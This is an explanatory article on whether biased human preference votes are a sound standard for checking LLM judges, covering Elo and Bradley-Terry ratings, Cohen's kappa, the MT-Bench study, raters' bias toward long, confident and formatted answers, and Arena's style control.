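# Biased human preference ratings as the standard for checking AI judges

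## What is a preference rating, and why are AI judges checked against it?

A preference rating is a person's judgment of how good a language model's answer is, usually given as a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Companies and researchers use these choices to rank chatbots and to train them. Because people are slow and expensive, developers leave much of the choosing to another language model, called a model judge. To decide whether to trust the judge, they usually check whether its choices match people's. But people also respond to an answer's length, layout and confident tone, and they sometimes miss factual errors, so a judge that matches their choices may have the same biases and miss the same errors.

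### One prompt, two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of the problem. The prompt asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer gives the total, 19, in a single sentence. The other splits the inequality into two cases, correctly derives −15 < x < 5, and starts listing the integers from −14 to 4, but miscounts them as 20.

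A person who scores or compares answers is a rater, and a rater who picks the better answer in this pair casts a preference vote. Some raters would count the integers, while others would reward the answer that shows its working. The vote records the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

A model judge receives the prompt, both answers and instructions. Here the judge was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and the instructions told it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers. GPT-4 reproduced the longer answer's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and picked that answer.

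The remaining way is to check the facts. The integers from −14 to 4 are fourteen negatives, zero and four positives, or 19 in all, so the one-sentence answer is right. GPT-4 also got 19 when the researchers gave it the question without any answers. A label that comes from an answer key, a program test or a proof is called a correctness label.

Most requests to chatbots have no such label. MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, includes a request for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and a program cannot easily tell whether a blog post is engaging. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. They work tolerably well when good answers resemble one another, but two excellent posts about Hawaii may share almost no phrasing, so a low score is weak evidence that a post is bad. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang,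 Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that a definitive right answer is hard to establish for many complex tasks, and sometimes unattainable. They had two graduate students label the same sample of chatbot comparisons and told them to fact-check with a search engine. The two still disagreed on 10 to 20% of the comparisons, mostly because the prompts had no single right answer.

Researchers turned to human votes partly because they had nothing better, and partly because the existing tests seemed to miss what users cared about. In the study that made preference the standard, Zheng and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, a raw language model from Meta, and trained it further on about 3,000 high-quality ChatGPT conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its MT-Bench score, which GPT-4 awarded on a ten-point scale, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. The trained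 version is far more useful than the raw model, but the researchers' explanation for the gain is that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style preferred by GPT-4 and, approximately, by people. Style here means how an answer presents its content (length, formatting, tone, wording) as opposed to what it asserts.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of preference votes is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. These visitors are crowd raters, a term that also covers paid online workers but not expert raters, who have relevant training.

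Chiang and colleagues asked raters for a comparison instead of a score out of ten because they reasoned that it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale, and easier to have them say which of two answers they prefer. Later evidence supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so raters' absolute standards rose as AI improved. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Comparisons are therefore steadier than scores, but they can still be inaccurate, since a constant preference for long answers would also produce steady comparisons.

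Turning a heap of pairwise votes into a ranking takes a statistical model. Arena began with the Elo system from chess, in which each competitor has a rating R and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, includes a December 2023 leaderboard that rates GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and an older version, GPT-4-0613, at 1153. The exponent is (1153 − 1217)/400 = −0.16, and 10 to that power is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a visitor prefers the newer model is 1/1.69, or 59%. With a gap of 64 points, the lower-ranked model should therefore still win about four votes in ten. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

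Classic Elo updates the two ratings after every game, by an amount proportional to the difference between the actual and the predicted result. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits chess players, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does neither, and the site holds the full history of votes anyway. So LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise wins and losses into one rating per competitor. It uses the same curve, usually written with the natural exponential:

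P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Here ξ is a model's strength, and multiplying it by about 174 gives points on the Elo scale. The fitting procedure uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because the site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, Chiang and colleagues also give less weight to each vote on a more common pair.

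Both formulas use only which models were compared and which one won, not whether their answers were correct. An Arena rating is best read as a forecast of how similar visitors will vote on similar prompts.

The same curve is also used to train reward models, which learn, usually from preference votes, to give an answer a numerical score. In the standard recipe, developers feed the reward model pairs of answers and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability that raters prefer one answer to the other. They adjust the model until the answer that raters chose tends to score higher. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), once model judges aligned well enough with people on many open-ended tasks, developers also began using their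 verdicts for comparing models, reward modelling and filtering synthetic training data. A bias that a judge shares with human raters can therefore be passed on to new chatbots.

### Agreement, and agreement corrected for chance

Researchers decide whether to trust an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with a set of labels, called the validation target. For open-ended chat, these labels are nearly always preference votes. The usual measure is agreement, the share of comparisons in which two evaluators pick the same answer.

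Raw agreement flatters everyone a little, since two coin-flippers choosing between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a rater agree on 85 comparisons out of 100. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. If each picks the left-hand answer 80 times out of 100, p_e rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.53.

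Correcting for chance agreement can make a judge look much worse. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which a judge and human experts had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and complain that the field still treats raw agreement as the main result. Their judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. That gap probably overstates the role of chance, because the percentage leaves out comparisons that raters called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. Without ties, and with the two options chosen equally often, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, as above. Even that higher kappa makes the judge sound much further from perfect than "85% agreement" does.

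Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the raters both tend to prefer longer answers, their matching picks count as real agreement, and kappa goes up.

### The 2023 study

Checking judges against votes goes back largely to the study by Zheng and colleagues, who used two sets of votes to test whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up request, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 itself to the raw LLaMA-13B. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. The study calls them experts because it considers graduate students more skilled than average crowd workers. Each rater judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and the pay was $20 for 20 questions. A historian could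 easily have been given code to judge, although raters could skip up to five questions and could see a reference solution for some of the maths and reasoning problems. Their instructions resembled GPT-4's, which listed accuracy as one of six factors, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The raters cast about 3,000 votes in total.

The other set was a random sample of 3,000 votes from Arena, cast from 2,114 internet addresses by visitors whom nobody paid or screened.

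GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The researchers counted a win only if the same answer won both times and called everything else a tie.

| Votes | Ties | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question | left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-Bench, first question | counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
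| MT-Bench, follow-up | counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Arena | left out | 87% | none reported | 50% |
| Arena | counted | 64% | none reported | 33% |

The well-known figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters excludes ties. On the first MT-Bench questions, that leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons, so the figure omits more than a third of the cases, presumably the closer ones. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with raters about 70% of the time when the models were of similar strength, and nearly 100% of the time when they were badly mismatched. Including many easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against a raw LLaMA model, therefore raises the overall figure. Developers today mostly want to compare models of similar strength, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

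It is also tempting to read 85% against 81% as proof that the judge beats a human rater. Zheng and colleagues themselves explain why the comparison favours the judge. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, which is 33%, but a judge that picks A agrees with two raters out of three, which is 67%. A comparison with the majority vote comes out differently: without ties, individual raters matched the majority 90% of the time on the first questions and GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time. (A rater's own vote counts towards the majority, so the 90% is somewhat generous to the humans.)

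When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This may mean that GPT-4 can help people judge better, as the researchers suggest, or that a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not it is correct. The votes came without correctness labels, so there is no way to tell which.

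Zheng and colleagues described a model judge as a scalable and explainable way to approximate human preferences, and thought the method might become a standard. They recommended using it alongside tests of knowledge and skill, not in place of them. They acknowledged that their study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure and largely neglects honesty. They did not argue that a judge that agrees with human raters is right about the facts.

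### What later work made of the figure

Three years later, papers on quite different subjects rely on the figure. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite the over-80% result when they introduce judges for an AI coach that trains dental hygienists. *MindTailor* (2026), which concerns emotional support, uses the two human-human agreement rates from 2023, 63% with ties and 81% without, as the standard for its own judges. Those rates come from graduate students comparing 2023 chatbots on general questions, and it is not obvious why they should be the standard for judging emotional support. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, cite the study as showing that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. They hold that a judge's usefulness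 ultimately depends on how well it matches human evaluations, and they train their judges directly on human ratings.

Some papers that cite the study overstate its findings. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) says the study showed on Arena that GPT-4 matches the human consensus more often than an individual rater does. The study did not measure a consensus on Arena, and on MT-Bench individual raters matched the consensus more often than GPT-4 did.

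Even if every citation were exact, a more basic difficulty would remain. DeShong and colleagues point out that two model judges can agree with each other and both be inaccurate, for instance because they share a bias. The same is true of a judge and a human rater. If a rater had voted for the long answer in the inequality example because it showed its working, GPT-4's wrong verdict would have counted as a success, and a judge that picked 19 would have lost a point. Agreement shows that a judge resembles its raters, and how useful that is depends on what the raters were responding to.

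## Do raters miss factual errors when an answer sounds confident?

Crowd raters often miss factual errors, and seem to miss more when the answer sounds confident. The evidence goes back to two 2023 studies in which researchers varied the style or accuracy of answers and measured the effect on ratings. The chatbots in both studies are long out of date, but the experiments are mainly about people. Later work with newer models has repeated some of the results and complicated others.

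### Which errors lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what goes into a single quality score. They collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts from the source datasets.

One group of crowd raters checked texts for ten types of error, answering yes or no for each: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, posing as a person or offering to do things a chatbot cannot do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions on format or length, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting material in the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group never saw the list and scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Keeping the groups apart was sensible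 because when the error-checkers also gave an overall score, their scores correlated more closely with the errors, so the list had changed what they paid attention to.

The researchers then estimated how many points each error costs:

score ≈ b − w₁ × (refusal) − w₂ × (factual error) − w₃ × (repetition) − …

Each bracket is 1 if raters reported that error and 0 if they did not, and b is the score of a text with no reported errors. The researchers used a Lasso regression, which finds the weights that best fit the scores while penalizing their total size, so that small weights become exactly zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so their weights are not evidence that raters ignore harmful content.

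A small weight on factual errors could mean that raters notice them but care little, or that they miss them. The regression cannot separate the two, because the people who gave the scores were not the people who reported the errors. It probably also makes raters look more indifferent than they are. Reports of factual errors were less consistent than reports of any other kind (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, against 0.94 for refusals), and noisy reports pull a regression weight towards zero. Raters also reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models, which is odd.

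As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a completely different prompt. Raters scored these lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in these answers, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false, and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a three-round evaluation of several chatbots. Evaluators didn't separate correctness from relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. This evidence is largely qualitative, so it adds only a little support to the earlier result.

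### Turning the tone up and down

If first impressions affect how raters search for errors, an answer's tone should matter. Hosking and colleagues tested this with 1,500 new answers from five models, using the same kinds of prompt. They aimed to vary assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer states its claims, whether or not they are true. To do this, they placed a hidden instruction, known as a system prompt, before the user's request. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two others were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Another group of raters confirmed that the instructions had worked.

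Telling a model to sound unsure may change its facts as well as its wording, so the researchers needed an estimate of the true error rates. They checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Their paper calls these labels "expert", in quotation marks, and acknowledges that they are not strictly unbiased.

The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests, against 3.5% at baseline. With refusals left out, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

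| Instruction on tone | Crowd raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures in the two columns change in opposite directions. The authors found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but the crowd reported more. If raters simply overlooked a fixed share of errors, their figure would have fallen too. The increase suggests that they took the hesitant tone itself as a sign of error.

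The instructions told these raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and had to go through a list of errors for each answer, so many may not have checked the facts.

The authors' error rates come from small samples. They match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The crowd's rates cover roughly 300 answers per instruction before refusals are removed, so the gap between 7.1% for cautious answers and 2.2% for assertive ones is less likely to be chance. A safer conclusion is that the crowd reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, with no sign that the cautious answers really contained more.

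The gap between the crowd and the authors also comes partly from how the researchers combined the ratings. In the first experiment they took the most common verdict among four raters, and the second had a similar design, so an error that only one rater caught would usually not be counted. Individual raters were probably somewhat better than the comparison of 4.3% with 20.3% suggests, but that would not reverse the order of the tones.

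Complicated vocabulary had no comparable effect. The share of answers in which the crowd reported factual errors fell from 5.1% for simply worded answers to 4.4% for complex ones, and the authors' figure also fell, from 25.0% to 18.6%.

Across all the answers, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is unclear, because people may like assertive answers or good answers may come across as assertive. The rating form is another reason for caution, since it put the assertiveness scale under the heading "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was. A good answer is usually persuasive, so part of that 0.68 probably comes from the assertiveness scale also measuring quality.

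### Long and wrong against short and right

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), the other founding study, used deliberately planted errors, so the researchers knew in advance which answers were wrong. They chose 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out maths, coding and creative writing so that anybody could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, with a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50 for each of six kinds: correct, one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, correct with spelling mistakes, and correct with bad grammar. The researchers read every answer and edited those that did not match the intended version.

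The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing the twelve versions in every combination, for 40 questions and in both orders of presentation, gives 5,280 comparisons. The researchers divided these among 377 crowd raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, served as model judges. Twenty people the researchers called experts judged 200 of the comparisons. All had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which qualifies them to read English carefully but not especially to check facts.

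Wu and Aji turned the choices into ratings on the Elo scale, where every version starts at 1000. Half of the versions are enough to show the pattern:

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
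| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Based on the Elo ratings, a long answer with several major errors would be expected to beat a short correct one 58% of the time with crowd raters, 31% with experts and 21% with GPT-4. Among crowd raters, halving the length of a correct answer, a cut of 50 words, lowered its rating by 121 points. That was nearly twice the 66-point reduction from filling a long answer with major errors.

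Some of this comes from following instructions, since level of detail was one of the criteria the evaluators had to consider. Inattention probably explains some of it too. Even when both answers were long, the crowd's ratings predict only a 59% win rate for the correct one over the one with major errors. Random clicking would pull all the ratings towards 1000, and the crowd's ratings are close to that.

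The experts did better, but their 31% is a rough figure. With 200 comparisons spread over 66 pairings, they would have seen this pairing about three times, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the two versions fared against others. Their 270-point preference for long correct answers over long answers with major errors is much more reliable. The study's headline claim that judges forgive factual errors more readily than bad grammar fits GPT-4 but not the experts. GPT-4 rated ungrammatical answers below those with major errors, the crowd hardly distinguished between them, and the experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers that had the facts right.

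Crowd raters and experts had a kappa of only 0.08, barely better than chance. The experts agreed with GPT-4 about as little, at 0.09, so the low agreement does not show that the crowd was wrong and the experts right. Both figures include ties. Only GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed moderately with each other, at 0.51, but both rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. GPT-4's explanations show that it sometimes noticed major errors in an answer and still preferred it, so a judge can detect a mistake and give it too little weight.

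To keep length from compensating for errors, Wu and Aji had evaluators compare each pair of answers three times, for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated separate Elo ratings for each. On overall quality, GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors 110 Elo points above short correct ones. On accuracy alone, it rated them 165 points below. This worked only when GPT-4 got a separate prompt for each scale. When one prompt asked for all three verdicts, it again rated long answers with one minor error as more accurate than short correct ones.

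The separate scales did not help the crowd raters. When asked only about accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, a gap so small that they were about equally likely to prefer either. This partly answers the question the Lasso regression left open. The raters either missed the errors or did not read closely enough to look for them, rather than noticing the errors and deciding that other qualities mattered more.

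Because the researchers planted the errors and chose easy questions, the numbers do not apply directly to real chatbots. A made-up name in an answer about stress is almost impossible to detect without a search, and it hardly matters. Anyone should be able to reject ten cups of coffee a day, but on harder subjects people have less knowledge to judge an answer by. According to *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not distinguish AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and were willing to act on them.

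Wu and Aji also did not vary the tone of the answers. In their published examples, the wrong answers sound as confident as the correct ones, so the study shows that people miss errors in confident prose, but not how much the confidence contributes.

### What a longer explanation adds

A reader can reasonably prefer a longer answer because its reasoning may help them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw exam-style or trivia questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

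In one set of experiments, participants read explanations of three lengths. For the exam questions that GPT-3.5 answered, the longest had a median of 115 words and the middle ones 34. The shortest gave no reasoning, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants' confidence rose with each increase in length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not.

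The researchers measured how well participants could tell correct answers from incorrect ones by calculating how often they gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference. They reached about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' default explanations, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but participants could not recover it from the text.

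Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they chose to replace the model's answer to an exam question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. The instructions for the trivia questions also told them not to look anything up, so a motivated rater with a search engine might do much better.

Explanations, even empty ones, may sway people more in preference votes than in ordinary use. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that when people ranked answers side by side, they said they trusted an answer more if it came with a justification, even a fake one. When people rated one answer at a time, this advantage disappeared and nearly all answers scored close to 4 out of 5.

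### Do people trust confidence, or distrust doubt?

People might trust a confident answer because it expresses certainty, or merely because it expresses no doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for the second explanation. In the study, 25 people saw hard trivia questions, such as the capital of Palau, with only the opening words of an AI model's reply, for example "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and also when it was plain, such as "The answer is...". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up in about 90% of cases.

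The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern in datasets of human preference votes that developers use for training. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters seem to penalize doubt without rewarding certainty. The differences are small, though, and the data are observational, so the hedged answers may simply have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on exam questions, 32% of the answers with expressions of doubt were correct, against 53% of those with expressions of certainty. Distrusting hedged answers was therefore quite reasonable, and the more harmful habit was trusting confident ones, since nearly half of them were wrong.

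This does not fully match the earlier experiment on tone. In that experiment, removing caution accounted for part of the fall in reported errors, but adding assertiveness to the baseline halved them again. Some of the difference may arise because people who already rely on plain statements nine times out of ten cannot rely on emphatic ones much more.

People's reliance on confident or hedged wording varies with language and context, so a single number for the effect of tone would be misleading. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the trivia task with 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages. On average, participants relied on confident wording about 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. That is well below the 90% of the earlier study, but still high for models that are often wrong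 when they sound sure. The same people relied more readily on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is routine in Japanese and so carries less information. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), reliance on identical wording varied with the subject, the warmth of the model and the earlier interactions.

Relying on an answer is also different from checking it for mistakes, as a careful rater should. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test of such checking in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 crowd participants one picture with a short moral scenario, an AI model's verdict on it and the reasoning behind the verdict. In three quarters of the conditions, they altered the reasoning by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Separately, they made the wording hedged, neutral or confident. Participants then said whether the reasoning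 contained a factual or logical error.

They reported one in 50.4% of the hedged cases, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The main result of 2023 thus holds up with a much larger group of people and a known error in each altered text, although the effect is modest. How easy the error was to see mattered more: 69% of participants caught contradictions and 66% caught invented details, but only 39% noticed a missing step. (Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating.)

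Two details of the design make the effect of confidence harder to interpret. The neutral versions used words such as "likely" and "suggests", so the drop from neutral to confident could again come from losing a mild hedge. The percentages for tone also seem to include the unaltered explanations, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error that was not there. So a confident tone may make people worse at spotting errors, or just less inclined to complain about anything. Either may affect a preference vote in much the same way, because a rater who does not complain has no reason to mark the answer down.

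Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who caught the flaw agreed with the verdict much less than those who missed it, averaging 3.30 versus 4.08 on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.21 for reasoning with no planted flaw.

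## What do votes on public chatbot arenas reward?

Voters on public arenas tend to pick longer answers and, to a lesser extent, answers with more formatting, a more upbeat tone and more citations. They also tend to pick models that do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. These findings are all associations, so they don't show that voters chose an answer because it was long, let alone that its length fooled them.

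### Voting on your own question

In the experiments on factual errors, researchers chose the questions and often told raters what to look for. Arena visitors write their own questions and don't have to check anything before voting. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search Arena* that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. This gives visitors one clear advantage over paid raters, who have to guess.

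Researchers can hardly ever check one arena vote against another. Paid annotation projects often give the same item to several people, as Hosking and colleagues did, so they can measure how consistent the raters are and outvote a careless one. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes about 128,000 Arena votes, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Most pairs of answers therefore have only one vote.

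Votes can also depend on earlier answers in the conversation. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to vote, ask a follow-up question and vote again on two new models, which both receive the previous winner's answer as context. LMArena (2025) found that about 30% of votes came after the first one in a session. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores of the two Gemini models that LMArena examined closely fell less when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model, so some of the drop may reflect a mismatch between Gemini's answers and another model's earlier text.

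Before calculating ratings, Arena drops voters with statistically odd patterns, thins out very common prompts (about 10% of votes) and removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena now corrects for both biases. None of these steps checks whether the voter picked a correct answer. Arena introduced a separate factuality ranking in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*.

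### How style control works

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, tied for sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many users' experience suggested that Claude should rank higher. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tested whether presentation explained rankings like this. Its method, style control, adds measured differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model so that the ratings exclude their estimated effect.

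The first version used four features: an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature f, the method calculates a relative difference between the two answers:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20. This makes sense because a reader would barely notice the first gap. The method then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers on the site. The prediction becomes:

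P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The ξs are the models' strengths, as before, and the γs are the style coefficients. The fitting procedure estimates both from the same votes. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often than usual when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

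The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, but one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. That is a 56% chance, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points. The formatting coefficients were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold, each adding less than one percentage point to the chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

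A 56% chance may not sound like much, but it was enough to reorder the leaderboard, where many models were close together:

| Model | Rank, no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
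| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell furthest and Claude 3 Opus rose furthest. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. On a subset of harder prompts, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fourth to third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to tie for first.

The length coefficient would be positive whether voters liked length for its own sake or longer answers were simply better, so adjusting for length may remove more than bias. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In that case, style control takes away credit that the model earned. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials. Votes alone cannot show whether the adjustment brings rankings closer to accuracy.

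### What Arena adjusts for now

Style control began as an optional view. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in its ranking of models that search the web, and it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for that ranking while it investigated. For ordinary text, LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time.

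*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the features. A Gemini model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These raw win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. In the regression, every tone coefficient was less than a fifth as large as the one for length, and the emoji coefficient was close to zero.

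Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The researchers think this is probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them, so a polite answer doesn't do what they asked. When the rankings accounted for tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta had customized that version of Maverick to optimize for human preference.

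### The longer answer won 72% of the time

A much smaller arena in October 2026 produced a higher figure for length. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same base model and six days to train it into a chatbot. Visitors then compared the chatbots' answers on a site modelled on Arena, either online or at COLM, a language-model conference in San Francisco. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

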